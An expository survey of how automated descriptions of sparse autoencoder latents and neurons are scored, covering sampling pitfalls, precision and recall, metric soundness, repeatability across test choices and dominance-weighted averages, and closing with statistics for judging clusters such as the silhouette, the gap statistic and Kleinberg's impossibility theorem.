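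Intervention scoring tests descriptions of such effects. Researchers artificially activate the latent while the model writes, then measure how much more probable the description looks to a scorer that reads the result:

S = average of [log p(description | altered text) − log p(description | normal text)]

If the two log probabilities are −14 and −20, S is 6. A strong enough intervention can make the model repeat a single word, which is easy to describe, so comparisons are fair only between interventions that change the model's predictions by the same amount. Latents with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores, which suggests that some of them are meaningful but should be described by their effects on the output instead of the inputs that activate them. *From Input to Output* (2026) therefore counts an interpretation as a success only if it passes tests of both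 the latent's inputs and its outputs.

### How the choice of passages affects the score

EleutherAI, the research group that developed several of these tests, gives the example of a latent that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" is too broad, and "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow. Suppose one passage in 2,000 contains "stop" without either word before it. If a tester draws 50 non-activating passages at random, there is a 97.5% chance that the sample includes no such passage and the broad description gets a perfect score. If the tester instead picks 50 non-activating passages that contain "stop", the broad description is wrong about all 50, and its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on activating and non-activating passages) falls to 50%.

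Like random intruders, random non-activating passages are therefore too easy to rule out, and the problem gets worse as dictionaries grow and latents become more specific. Paulo and colleagues suggest using passages that activate a different latent with a similar decoder direction. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses up to 50 such passages per latent alongside 50 random ones. It also has two language models grade each other's descriptions.

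A purely random test set has the opposite problem for rare latents, because it may contain no activations. Zhang and Wang imagine a latent that responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles and is active on 0.01% of tokens. A random sample of 1,000 tokens has a 90% chance of containing no activations of this latent. A description that mentions only Socrates would then look perfect, because predicting "inactive" for every token would be correct.

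In their alternative, the scorer ranks three passages by activation, one each from the low, middle and high parts of the feature's range. Guessing gets the full order right one time in six. They tested this on 80 artificial features, each with a correct description and one that swapped the middle and high activations. The ranking test scored the correct description higher for all 80, while tests of whether a feature fires at all did so for at most 22. This follows partly from the design, since the swap doesn't change which passages activate the feature, but it does show that detection and fuzzing can miss errors about how strongly a feature activates.

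The way a test presents its passages can also give away the answer. Chen examined fuzzing results stored on Neuronpedia, a public website of latents and their descriptions. In activating passages, the software marked only the tokens with at least 30% of the passage's peak activation. In non-activating passages, it marked random tokens, as many as had any activation in the average activating passage. Non-activating passages therefore had more marks, 3.6 on average compared with 1.9. A rule given the number of marks in the non-activating passages, but not the text or the description, reached a balanced accuracy of 96.9%, compared with 83.8% for the language models, which were given both.

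Chen found no evidence that the language models were relying on this clue. Removing it didn't change the average score of the one model tested. Chen doesn't conclude that published rankings of dictionaries are wrong. In passages without such clues, one scorer's predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the true activations when given the real descriptions and 0.01 when given shuffled ones, so the descriptions carry information. But a fuzzing score of 0.84 is hard to interpret if a rule that ignores the description can score 0.97. Chen recommends reporting the score of the best such rule next to every score.

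### The illusion created by top activations

The choice of activating passages also matters. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) examined the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT, an early language model from Google. On questions from Quora, neuron 221 seemed to respond to those about the meaning of songs. On one set of Wikipedia sentences, its top examples all began with a date. Its top examples from novels described someone taking an object out of a briefcase, pocket or coat.

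Each set of sentences had a clear theme, so someone who checked only one collection of text would have been confident in the wrong description. Across four collections, the researchers found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. Two annotators both saw a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences for neurons and 82% of those for random directions, compared with 14% of the sets of random sentences. A theme among the top sentences is therefore no evidence that a direction is special.

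Bolukbasi and colleagues offer two main explanations. Each collection occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, so the sentences furthest along any direction differ from one collection to the next. Nearby sentences also tend to be similar, so the few furthest along a direction usually share a theme, whatever that direction represents. They recommend checking every interpretation on several collections.

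Sampling from the whole range of activations also helps, although it doesn't replace a second source of text. Paulo and colleagues found that scorers using descriptions written from the strongest examples were better at rejecting non-activating passages but missed more weakly activating ones. A test that uses only strong activations would not detect those misses.

### Base rates, precision and recall

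Even with well-chosen passages, a balanced test can greatly overstate how well a description predicts a rare latent. Suppose a description fits 90% of the passages that activate a latent and 5% of those that don't. Its balanced accuracy is (90% + 95%)/2, or 92.5%.

If a latent is active in one passage out of 10,000, its description might fit 90% of the passages that activate it and 5% of the rest. In a million passages, the description would then fit 90 of the 100 that activate the latent and 49,995 of the 999,900 that don't. Only 90 of the 50,085 passages that fit the description, or about 0.2%, would activate the latent.

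Four common measures describe this outcome. Let "both" be the number of passages that fit the description and also activate the latent:

- precision = both / (passages that fit the description)
- recall = both / (passages that activate the latent)
- F1 = 2 × both / (passages that fit + passages that activate)
- intersection over union (IoU) = both / (passages that fit, activate or do both)

Here precision is 0.18%, recall is 90%, F1 is 0.36% and IoU is 0.18%.

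These definitions treat the latent's activity as the truth and the description as the prediction, as does *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025). Many other studies do the reverse. For example, when Chanin and colleagues measured how well a latent detected words starting with S, they treated the spelling as the truth and the latent's activity as the prediction. Reversing the roles leaves F1 and IoU unchanged but swaps precision and recall, so a "high-precision" latent in one paper may be a "high-recall" one in another.

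The description in the example reaches 50% precision only if it wrongly fits no more than about 0.009% of non-activating passages. A test with 100 random non-activating passages can't establish that, because even if the description fits none of them, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. Confirming a rate below 0.009% would take about 33,000 passages per latent. It is much less work to collect text that fits the description and check whether the latent fires.

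### A test of highly scored descriptions

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) measured the precision and recall of descriptions for 300 of the roughly 1,700 GPT-2 XL neurons whose descriptions had simulation scores of at least 0.8. To measure precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases covered by each description and put them into sentences. To measure recall, they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the description covered it.

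The descriptions had an average precision of 0.64, recall of 0.50 and F1 of 0.56, even though they were among the best 0.6% by simulation score. For instance, a neuron described as responding to days of the week fired on "Wednesday" but not "Thursday". Within this group, a higher simulation score did not mean a higher F1 (correlation −0.1), though the scores covered such a narrow range that a strong correlation was unlikely. The test was also strict because it counted any activation above zero as firing, whereas simulation scores depend mostly on strong activations.

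Huang and colleagues illustrate the mismatch with a neuron that fires only on "2000" but is described as "year 2000 and 2001", so half of what the description covers is wrong. A simulation test with five top-activating passages and five random ones can detect the error only if a random passage contains "2001". If 1% of passages contain it, the chance that at least one of the five does is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%. In the other 95% of tests, the description can score perfectly.

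They also tested whether the neurons do what their descriptions suggest. The model completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a neuron represents the year, giving it the value it has for "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. The researchers chose groups of neurons by their descriptions and swapped their values this way in several tasks. In most tasks, the swaps changed the answer no more often than swaps of randomly chosen neurons. Neurons described as responding to numbers did somewhat better. In every task, swapping neurons chosen because their activity tracked the relevant words had much larger effects. The layers therefore contained neurons that mattered, but the descriptions did not identify them.

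Some of the trouble comes from vague wording. More than 30% of the descriptions contain the phrase "related to", and it is unclear whether "pizza and related food items" covers pasta. The descriptions are of neurons, which often respond to several things, so descriptions of autoencoder latents might do better on the same test.

### Which metrics detect a wrong description

Researchers have graded descriptions in many ways, often without explaining their choice. Oikarinen and colleagues show that 19 studies of image and language models fit a single framework. In each study, a metric compares a neuron's or latent's activations on a set of inputs with labels for whether the description fits each input. The labels may come from people, a data set, a language model or the instructions used to generate the inputs.

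Their introductory example is a neuron that responds to pets. It fires on pictures of two dogs and a cat, but not on pictures of a bear, a monkey or a flamingo.

| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the correct description of a neuron is "pet", the overly broad "animal" does just as well on recall, and the overly narrow "dog" and "cat" do just as well on precision, so only IoU identifies "pet" as the best description. In a very common test, people see the inputs that most strongly activate a neuron and say whether the description fits them. This measures only recall, so it can't distinguish a correct description from one that is too broad.

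Oikarinen and colleagues turned the example into two tests of the metrics. The missing-labels test starts with a correct description and removes half of its positive labels at random, as if the description were too narrow. The extra-labels test adds as many false positive labels as there were true ones, as if the description were too broad. A sound metric should give a lower score in both cases. They applied the tests to real neurons and other units in image and language models. They also used simulated neurons that matched their descriptions perfectly and were active on between 0.01% and 50% of inputs. To pass, a metric's score had to fall by at least 0.001 in more than 90% of cases on every version of both tests.

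The table shows how often some of the 18 metrics fell by that much for real neurons and units. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, averages precision over all levels of recall.

| Metric | Missing labels | Extra labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99% | 100% | Pass |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | Pass |
| AUPRC | 96% | 99% | Pass |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | Pass |
| IoU | 94% | 100% | Pass |
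| Recall | 99% | 0% | Fail |
| Precision | 46% | 100% | Fail |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | Fail |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% | Fail |
| AUROC | 95% | 59% | Fail |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 88% | 60% | Fail |

Only the first five passed. Two others were borderline, and the remaining 11 failed.

Most failures have the same cause as the base-rate problem. Suppose a latent is active on 0.1% of inputs and its description is perfect. Doubling the number of positive labels makes half of them false, so IoU drops from 1 to 0.5. But the false labels affect only 0.1% of the inactive inputs, so balanced accuracy drops from 1 to just 0.9995. Nearly every metric passes the extra-labels test when latents are active on more than 10% of inputs, but autoencoder latents are usually active much less often.

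Correlation passed when the inputs were sampled uniformly but failed when they combined top-activating and random passages, so the original simulation score used a sound metric on unsuitable passages. Detection and fuzzing should have the same weakness as balanced accuracy and AUROC when their non-activating passages are random, although Oikarinen and colleagues did not test them by name.

Passing is a minimum requirement, so the researchers also compared the metrics on neurons with known functions, such as those in the last layer of an image classifier. They scored every pairing of a neuron with a candidate description and measured how consistently the correct pairs ranked highest, where 1 is perfect. Correlation did best at 0.88, followed by cosine similarity at 0.87, AUPRC at 0.84, and F1 and IoU at 0.81. Correlation with top-and-random sampling reached only 0.66. Neurons with known functions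 may not be typical of the rest of a network, so the exact ranking is less certain than the test failures. Another weakness of cosine similarity is that adding a constant to a neuron's activations changes its score.

This advice is hard to follow for rare latents, because a uniform sample large enough to include many activations needs a huge number of labels. One solution is to oversample activating passages and then weight the results by how common each kind of passage is, as in the base-rate example. Another is to measure precision on generated text and recall on existing text, as Huang and colleagues did, and combine them into F1. Generated text isn't enough by itself, because testers usually treat all other text as not fitting the description, including text that does fit.

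### Whether a latent fires on new text

When a latent doesn't fire on text that fits its description, the problem may be in either the latent or the description. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested the latent without using a description. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 short passages that activate a latent, had it write ten similar ones, and measured the share that activated the latent, which they call sensitivity. This corresponds to precision as Oikarinen and colleagues define it, with the passages treated as a perfect description. In early trials, adding an automated description to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the latent, apparently because many descriptions were too general.

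They applied the method to a dictionary of about a million latents from Gemma-2-2B. Most latents did well, but some with high autointerpretability scores did not. Of 1,347 latents that scored at least 0.9, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer.

The new texts could have been poor imitations, so the researchers had people compare them with the originals without knowing where each came from. People judged 79% of the texts that failed to activate a latent indistinguishable from passages that activated it, almost the same as the 83% for passages that did activate it. The latents, rather than the texts, therefore caused most of the failures. Feature absorption could produce this pattern, since a general latent then doesn't activate where a more specific one activates instead.

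Sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew. In Google's public autoencoders for this model, it averaged 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 with a million. The same trend appeared in smaller dictionaries of seven designs, including Matryoshka autoencoders, whose nested groups are meant to prevent such problems. These averages cover only latents that fired often enough to supply 15 passages and still fired when the researchers shortened those passages. That excluded 79% of the sample at a million latents, so the sensitivity of rare latents and those that depend on long contexts remains unknown.

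## How repeatable automated scores are and how they are averaged

A description's score depends partly on choices unrelated to the latent, such as which test passages the tester draws. If those choices change the score a lot, a gap between two dictionaries may only reflect a difference in testing. The suite by Karvonen and colleagues tests each description on 14 passages: ten random ones, two that activate the latent most strongly, and two drawn with probability proportional to activation. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) cites the same defaults but describes two random passages, two strongly activating ones, and ten drawn by activation. If random passages never activate the latent, a judge that always answers "inactive" would score 71% on the first mix and 14% on the second.

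### Three measures of repeatability

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between latents:

ICC = (variance between latents) / (variance between latents + variance within latents)

The variance within latents is how much a single latent's score changes when the tester repeats the measurement. By a common guideline, an ICC below 0.5 is poor and one of at least 0.75 is good. Suppose a tester scores latents A and B twice, with newly drawn passages each time:

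| | A, run 1 | A, run 2 | B, run 1 | B, run 2 | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatable | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.96 |
| Not repeatable | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.8 | −0.85 |

In the first row, the variance within latents is 0.005. The latents' averages, 0.85 and 0.35, have a variance of 0.125. Noise accounts for 0.005/2 of that, which leaves 0.1225 between latents, so the ICC is 0.1225/(0.1225 + 0.005), or 0.96. In the second row, the latents' averages are closer together than we would expect from noise alone, so the estimate is negative. The average of A and B is 0.6 in every run of both rows, so someone who looked only at that average would miss the problem in the second row.

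Another measure compares lists of the highest-scoring latents. The Jaccard overlap is the number of latents on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two random lists of k latents out of N have an overlap of about k/(2N − k), or 0.02 for lists of ten out of 250. Lift is the actual overlap divided by the overlap expected by chance. Two lists of ten that share two latents have an overlap of 2/18, or 0.11, and a lift of 5.4. Identical lists have a lift of 49.

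Variance decomposition splits the variation in scores by source. It treats each score as an overall average plus separate contributions from the latent, the text corpus, the draw of passages and other factors, and estimates how much each contribution varies. If the corpus contributions had a variance of 0.03, the autoencoder type contributions had a variance of 0.01, and nothing else varied, the corpus would account for 75% of the total variance.

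### Changing one testing choice at a time

Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, applied all three measures to autoencoders from Pythia-160M, a small research model, and Apertus-8B, a multilingual Swiss model about 50 times larger. They aimed for about 250 active latents per experiment and varied five things:

- **Corpus:** the Pile (the mixed collection used to train the autoencoders), C4 web text, Wikipedia, or code from GitHub
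- **Draw:** five random selections of ten passages from a latent's 100 strongest
- **Explainer:** Google's Gemini Flash or OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini
- **Wording:** the original description or one of three paraphrases
- **Autoencoder type:** BatchTopK, Matryoshka or standard

Gemini Flash did all the scoring. The study used simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. To measure purity, a language model rates how clearly each passage expresses the described concept. The tester then discards unclear cases and calculates average precision, which is high if the passages that express the concept are also the ones that activate the latent most. The paper's appendix says in one sentence that purity needs no language model, but it also gives a procedure that uses one and the prompt for it.

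The table shows the ICC for each score, with Pythia first and Apertus second.

| What varied | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

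Simulation and detection scores barely depended on wording, and detection scores also stayed largely repeatable when the explainer changed. But simulation and purity scores were not repeatable at all when new passages were drawn. One Pythia latent received almost the same description in all five draws, "algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions" or something close to it. Its simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, while its detection score was 0.65 every time. Agreement between descriptions therefore doesn't establish that their scores are reliable.

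The ten latents with the highest simulation scores also changed from draw to draw, overlapping no more than chance would predict (a lift of 0.8 on Pythia and 1.0 on Apertus). Detection's average on Pythia stayed between 0.61 and 0.63, but its top-ten lists had a lift of only 2.1, about twice the overlap expected by chance. A researcher who selects the top-scoring latents for closer study could therefore get a mostly different set from another draw, even though the dictionary's average would look the same.

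### How far these results generalize

Some of the unreliability may be specific to this pipeline. Van der Ben and colleagues describe average scores as mostly stable, but Pythia's average simulation scores in the five draws were 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12. With about 240 latents, chance variation that was independent for each latent would move the average by only about 0.02. Apertus's averages followed almost the same pattern, at 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13. The most likely cause is something that was the same for every latent within a draw but changed between draws, such as how the software selected or ordered the test passages.

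The results for fuzzing may not generalize either. Average fuzzing scores were between 0.51 and 0.57, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing, whereas Paulo and colleagues had found a median of 0.76 with their version. For detection, the ICC across draws was low partly because the latents had similar scores. The standard deviation of those scores was about 0.05, and a score changes by the same amount if the judge changes its answer on one of the ten activating passages.

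Van der Ben and colleagues acknowledge that differences between corpora are harder to interpret because a latent may really be specialized. One latent was described as responding to product and service descriptions on the Pile but to "disclosures, revelations, or directives" on Wikipedia, and its simulation score fell from 0.81 to 0.44. Specialization less convincingly explains the disagreement between the Pile and C4, since both are largely general web text. The corpus also determines which latents a tester can score. Of the sampled Pythia latents, 258 were active on the Pile and 215 on Wikipedia.

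The four testing choices together accounted for more of the variation in every score than autoencoder type did, on both models. Autoencoder type had its largest share in detection scores on Apertus, at 11% according to the main text and 15% according to the appendix. For simulation scores on Pythia, the draw accounted for 50% of the variation, the corpus for 38% and autoencoder type for 2%, according to the appendix.

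Despite these shares, autoencoder type can noticeably affect a dictionary's average score. On Pythia, the average simulation score ranged from 0.60 to 0.76 across types and from 0.57 to 0.71 across corpora. The Matryoshka autoencoder scored lower than the standard one on simulation (0.60 against 0.76) but slightly higher on detection (0.68 against 0.66). The set-up also mattered. The BatchTopK dictionary for Apertus averaged 0.70 on detection in the comparison of autoencoder types but 0.62 in the comparison of explainers, although both used the Pile and Gemini Flash. A gap measured with one corpus and one draw is therefore weak evidence that one design is better.

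Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the evaluation with several draws and distrusting scores with an ICC below 0.5 or a top-list lift below 2. They tested reliability, not validity, and used only one scoring model and one layer of each language model.

### Why judges can agree on scores that don't repeat

Other studies find that automated judges agree closely with people and with each other. Jin and colleagues asked three people to describe 30 latents from the same examples given to the language model, then predict which of 15 new passages would activate each latent. Their predictions matched those of OpenAI's GPT-5-mini 97.3% of the time. The match rate is high partly because random passages are easy to reject. The correlation between human and model scores for the latents is more informative, and it averaged 0.74. Human and model judges agreed about as well on Paulo and Belrose's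 earlier intrusion test.

These studies had both judges read the same passages, while van der Ben and colleagues changed the passages. Suppose one set of 14 passages includes four borderline cases that every judge gets wrong, and another set has none. Two judges would each give the description 0.71 on the first set and 1.0 on the second. They would agree perfectly, but the score would depend on which passages were drawn. Both effects appear in the Apertus results, where detection had an ICC of 0.85 when two explainers worked from the same passages and 0.07 when the passages changed.

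A ranking of dictionaries can also be unreliable even when judges agree on it. Jin and colleagues scored five kinds of autoencoder with GPT-5-mini and again with the larger GPT-5, and the ranking was the same with both. With GPT-5-mini, the top four scored between 0.912 and 0.924. But when the researchers trained those four kinds from five random starts each, the differences nearly disappeared, with averages all between 0.930 and 0.931 and uncertainties of 0.005 to 0.012.

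### From single latents to a whole dictionary

A dictionary's score is usually a plain average over a sample of latents. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) averages the scores of 100 latents chosen at random. *ScopeSAE* (2026) also averages 100, but only from latents that pass filters for activation strength and number of contexts. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error is 0.01 for an average over 100 latents and 0.014 for the difference between two such averages. Sampling alone can therefore produce gaps as large as those between Jin and colleagues' top four.

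Zhang and Wang argue that an evaluator should first decide what a good dictionary would look like as a whole. They propose five criteria:

- **Non-redundancy:** no two latents represent the same concept.
- **Completeness:** the latents cover every concept.
- **Monosemanticity:** each latent represents only one concept.
- **No dead units:** every latent is active on some inputs.
- **Sparsity:** few latents are active on any one input.

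The first four describe a one-to-one match between latents and concepts. Sparsity is a separate requirement, because nobody could use an explanation that involves a thousand latents, even if each one were clear.

Across 246 public autoencoders, those that better preserved the language model's predictions tended to have lower description scores, with a rank correlation of −0.66 overall and −0.88 among dictionaries of about 4,000 latents. Choosing a dictionary by its average description score would therefore tend to favor one that captures less of what the model represents.

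### Latents that carry most of the activity

A plain average also counts every latent equally, although their activity is very unequal. Zhang and Wang define a latent's dominance on an input as its share of the total activity:

dominance = |zᵢ| / (|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

A latent's dominance is its share of the total activity, so three latents with activities of 6, 3 and 1 have dominances of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. In the median autoencoder, the ten most frequently active latents accounted for 7.8% of the activity on an input, and in some autoencoders they accounted for more than 30%. If activity were split evenly across a dictionary of 16,384 latents, any ten would account for 0.06%.

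Zhang and Wang developed Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation (DAME) to test whether these latents are as interpretable as the rest. DAME ranks latents by average dominance, divides them into quarters and samples 20 latents from each. A language model describes each sampled latent from the 20 passages that activate it most strongly. The latent's score is the judge's accuracy on the three-passage ranking test that they also tried on artificial features.

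Across more than 600 autoencoders, the most dominant quarter of latents averaged 61.8% and the rest 64.1%, compared with 16.7% from guessing. This small gap appeared in 65% of the autoencoders. It was larger for some designs, such as BatchTopK, whose most dominant quarter scored 61.5% and least dominant quarter 69.9%. JumpReLU and Gated autoencoders (a design that learns separately whether a latent fires and how strongly) showed no significant gap. Zhang and Wang suspect this is because their versions of these two designs had so many latents active at once. In a test on artificial activations with 128 known concepts, which needed no language model, the dominant quarter matched single concepts significantly less cleanly in 71 of 105 autoencoders, including all 15 JumpReLU ones.

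Jedryszek and Crook's study of a protein model provides some independent support. They found almost no clearly interpretable latents in the high-frequency band they examined first, so they focused their main test on less frequent ones.

However, some of the low scores may again reflect poor descriptions rather than mixed concepts. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) identifies roles for very frequently active latents, such as tracking position within a sentence or paragraph, or separating meaningful words from other tokens. A few strong examples might not reveal these roles.

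Dominant latents are also more often redundant. Zhang and Wang count two latents as redundant if their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the median autoencoder, latents in the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average active latent. One pair from Pythia-160M had a similarity of 0.74, although one latent was active mainly on "the" and the other on possessives such as "whose". The first was active 316 times and the second 57 times, but they were active together only seven times. Adding either direction to the model's activations usually made the same target word more likely. Each latent could get an accurate description and a high score, and the average would count them as two successes even though they have much the same effect on the model.

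### Plain and weighted averages

Weighting latents by their activity can reverse a comparison. Suppose two dictionaries have 100 latents each, and ten of them carry 40% of the activity:

| | Score of the 10 dominant latents | Score of the other 90 | Plain average | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary A | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Dictionary B | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.72 | 0.78 |

A's plain average is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.77, and its weighted average is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.68. A has more interpretable latents, but B is easier to interpret on a typical input.

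The differences Zhang and Wang measured are much smaller than in this example. Their overall figures give a plain average of 63.5%. Even if the dominant quarter carried 90% of the activity, the weighted average would be 62.0%. A shift of 1.5 points won't affect a comparison between very different dictionaries, but it could easily reorder designs within a point of each other.

An average weighted by activity is more relevant than an unweighted one to someone tracing which latents contributed to a model's answer, because they will mostly encounter the dominant latents. But it nearly ignores rare latents, which need to be interpretable if someone is searching the dictionary for rare concepts. Activity is also an imperfect measure of importance, because a strongly active latent may have little effect on the model's output.

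Weighting makes unreliable scores a bigger problem, because errors cancel out less when a few latents dominate the average. In the example, the weighted average of 100 latents is only about as precise as a plain average of 50. Zhang and Wang recommend reporting scores separately for each level of dominance, which avoids choosing a single set of weights.

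## Statistics for judging clusters

Scoring a feature by its written description requires a judge who can read, but statisticians who study clustering have long judged groupings from distances alone. Their problem is simpler than evaluating a feature dictionary because each item belongs to exactly one group. An internal index uses only the data and the grouping, and is high when items are close to their own group and far from others. An external index measures how well the grouping agrees with labels from another source. A third approach applies the same clustering method to artificial data with no groups and checks whether the real data give a better result.

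### The silhouette

Peter Rousseeuw introduced the silhouette, a widely used internal index, in 1987. For each item, let a be its average distance to the other items in its cluster, and b its average distance to the items in the nearest other cluster. The item's silhouette is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

An item's silhouette is near 1 if the item is deep inside its own cluster, 0 if it is on the border between two clusters, and negative if it is closer to another cluster. The silhouette of a clustering is the average over all items.

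For example, the points 0, 1, 10 and 11 can be split into the clusters {0, 1} and {10, 11}. For the point 0, a is 1 and b is (10 + 11)/2 = 10.5, so s is 9.5/10.5, or 0.90. For the point 1, b is 9.5 and s is 8.5/9.5, or 0.89. By symmetry, the other two points have the same two scores, so the average is 0.90. The clusters {0, 10} and {1, 11} would give an average of −0.45.

Now spread many points evenly between 0 and 1 and cut the line in half. There are no groups to find, but for a point at position x in the left half,

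a = x² + (½ − x)² and b = ¾ − x

The silhouette is 0.67 at the ends of the line, 0.75 in the middle of each half and 0 at the cut, with an average of 0.63. By common rules of thumb, an average above 0.5 is reasonable evidence of structure and one above 0.7 is strong evidence, so a researcher who followed them would report two real clusters. The silhouette is also undefined for a single cluster, so someone who picks the number of clusters with the highest silhouette can never conclude that the data has no clusters.

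In high-dimensional data, the silhouette can be misleading in the opposite way, because it can be low even when groups are well separated. Suppose two round groups have a standard deviation of 1 in each of 512 dimensions, and their centers are 6 apart. A boundary halfway between the centers would put 99.9% of items on the correct side. But random differences across the dimensions add up, so two items are typically about √1,024 = 32.0 apart if they come from the same group and √1,060 = 32.6 apart if they don't. The silhouette is only about 0.02. Network activations often have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so a low silhouette for them is weak evidence that groups are absent.

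### The gap statistic

Another internal measure is W(k), the sum of squared distances from each item to the center of its cluster when there are k clusters. As Tibshirani and Walther (2005) explain, W(k) tends to fall as k grows, and an informal rule is to choose the k where the curve bends and flattens. But the curve also falls for data without groups, so its shape is hard to interpret by itself.

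Tibshirani, Walther and Hastie (2001), in *Estimating the number of clusters in a data set via the gap*, compare the curve with what structureless data would produce:

1. Cluster the real data into k groups for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and record log W(k) each time.
2. Generate B artificial data sets of the same size without clusters, for example by spreading points evenly over the range of each variable.
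3. Cluster each artificial data set in the same way, and average its log W(k) with the others'.
4. Calculate the gap for each k: Gap(k) = (average artificial log W(k)) − (real log W(k)).
5. Choose the smallest k for which Gap(k) ≥ Gap(k + 1) − s(k + 1), where s is the standard deviation of the artificial values multiplied by √(1 + 1/B).

Cutting the evenly spread line in half divides W by four, which lowers log W by 1.39. The same cut lowers log W for the artificial data by the same amount, so Gap(2) equals Gap(1) apart from sampling noise, and the rule gives one cluster.

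Suppose half of a large set of points are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the other half between 10 and 11. The artificial points are spread evenly between 0 and 11. The table shows log(W/n), where n is the number of points, since dividing W by n doesn't change the gap.

| k | Real log W | Artificial log W | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 2.3 | −0.9 |
| 2 | −2.5 | 0.9 | 3.4 |
| 3 | −3.0 | 0.1 | 3.1 |

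A third cluster only cuts one of the real groups in half, which helps less than adding a third cluster does on the artificial line, so the gap peaks at two clusters.

In their simulations, Tibshirani and colleagues found that this method usually outperformed earlier ones. But the result depends on how "no clusters" is defined. Suppose the points lie evenly along the diagonal of a square. Cutting the diagonal in half lowers log W by 1.39. If the artificial points fill the whole square, cutting the square in half lowers log W by only 0.47, because the points remain as spread out as before in the other direction. The gap therefore rises by 0.92, and the method finds clusters in a line that has none. Spreading the artificial points along the data's main axes of variation (its principal components) fixes this case, though the method could still find false clusters in a curved line. R Documentation's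 *clusGap* page describes a setting for choosing how to spread the artificial points.

### Kleinberg's theorem and a reply

Some researchers have asked what any clustering method should satisfy, whatever the data. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, considered methods that take the distances between items and return a grouping, and proposed three requirements:

- **Scale invariance:** multiplying every distance by the same number doesn't change the grouping.
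- **Richness:** every possible grouping is the result for some set of distances.
- **Consistency:** shrinking distances within the clusters and stretching distances between them doesn't change the grouping.

Kleinberg proved that no method satisfies all three. Suppose one grouping divides the items into two halves, and a finer one splits each half into two quarters. By richness, some distances lead to the halves and others to the quarters. Now suppose the items within a quarter are extremely close, the two quarters of each half are moderately close, and the halves are very far apart. In large units, such as kilometers, all the distances within a half are small numbers, so consistency requires the method to return the halves. In small units, such as millimeters, even the distances between quarters are large numbers, so consistency requires it to return the quarters. But scale invariance requires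 the same grouping in both units, which is a contradiction.

Any two of scale invariance, consistency and richness can be satisfied together. Single linkage, which repeatedly merges the two closest groups, satisfies scale invariance and consistency but not richness if it stops at a fixed number of clusters. If it stops at a fixed distance, it satisfies richness and consistency but not scale invariance, because the result depends on the units.

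Ackerman and Ben-David (2008), in *Measures of Clustering Quality*, replied that the contradiction comes from asking for a single best grouping. They instead applied the requirements to a score for any grouping. Consistency then requires only that the shrinking and stretching not lower the grouping's score. Another grouping may improve more and end up with a higher score.

The relative margin is one score that meets all three requirements. It uses one item from each cluster as a center, divides every other item's distance to its nearest center by its distance to the second nearest, and averages these ratios. The score is the lowest average that any choice of centers gives, and lower is better. Suppose six pairs of points start at 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, with the points in each pair 1 apart. Treating each pair as a cluster scores about 0.1. If we move the pairs to 0, 10, 1,000, 1,010, 2,000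 and 2,010, the six clusters still score about 0.1, but they are no longer the best grouping, because merging them into three clusters now scores below 0.01.

Ackerman and Ben-David acknowledge that these requirements also admit unreasonable scores, and add a fourth, that the score must not depend on the identity of particular items. Even a reasonable score can mislead. Rescaling the data doesn't change the silhouette, and shrinking clusters or moving them apart never lowers it. Yet it gives 0.63 to points spread evenly along a line, which have no clusters.

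### Judging clusters by their purpose

A delivery company might divide that line into two zones, which would be useful because they are compact, whether or not a gap separates them. *Clustering strategy and method selection* (2015) calls such aims constructive, as opposed to realist aims, which concern groups that exist independently of the researcher. K-means suits the delivery company because it penalizes long distances within a cluster and ignores gaps. For the same reason, it may split a long, continuous object in an image.

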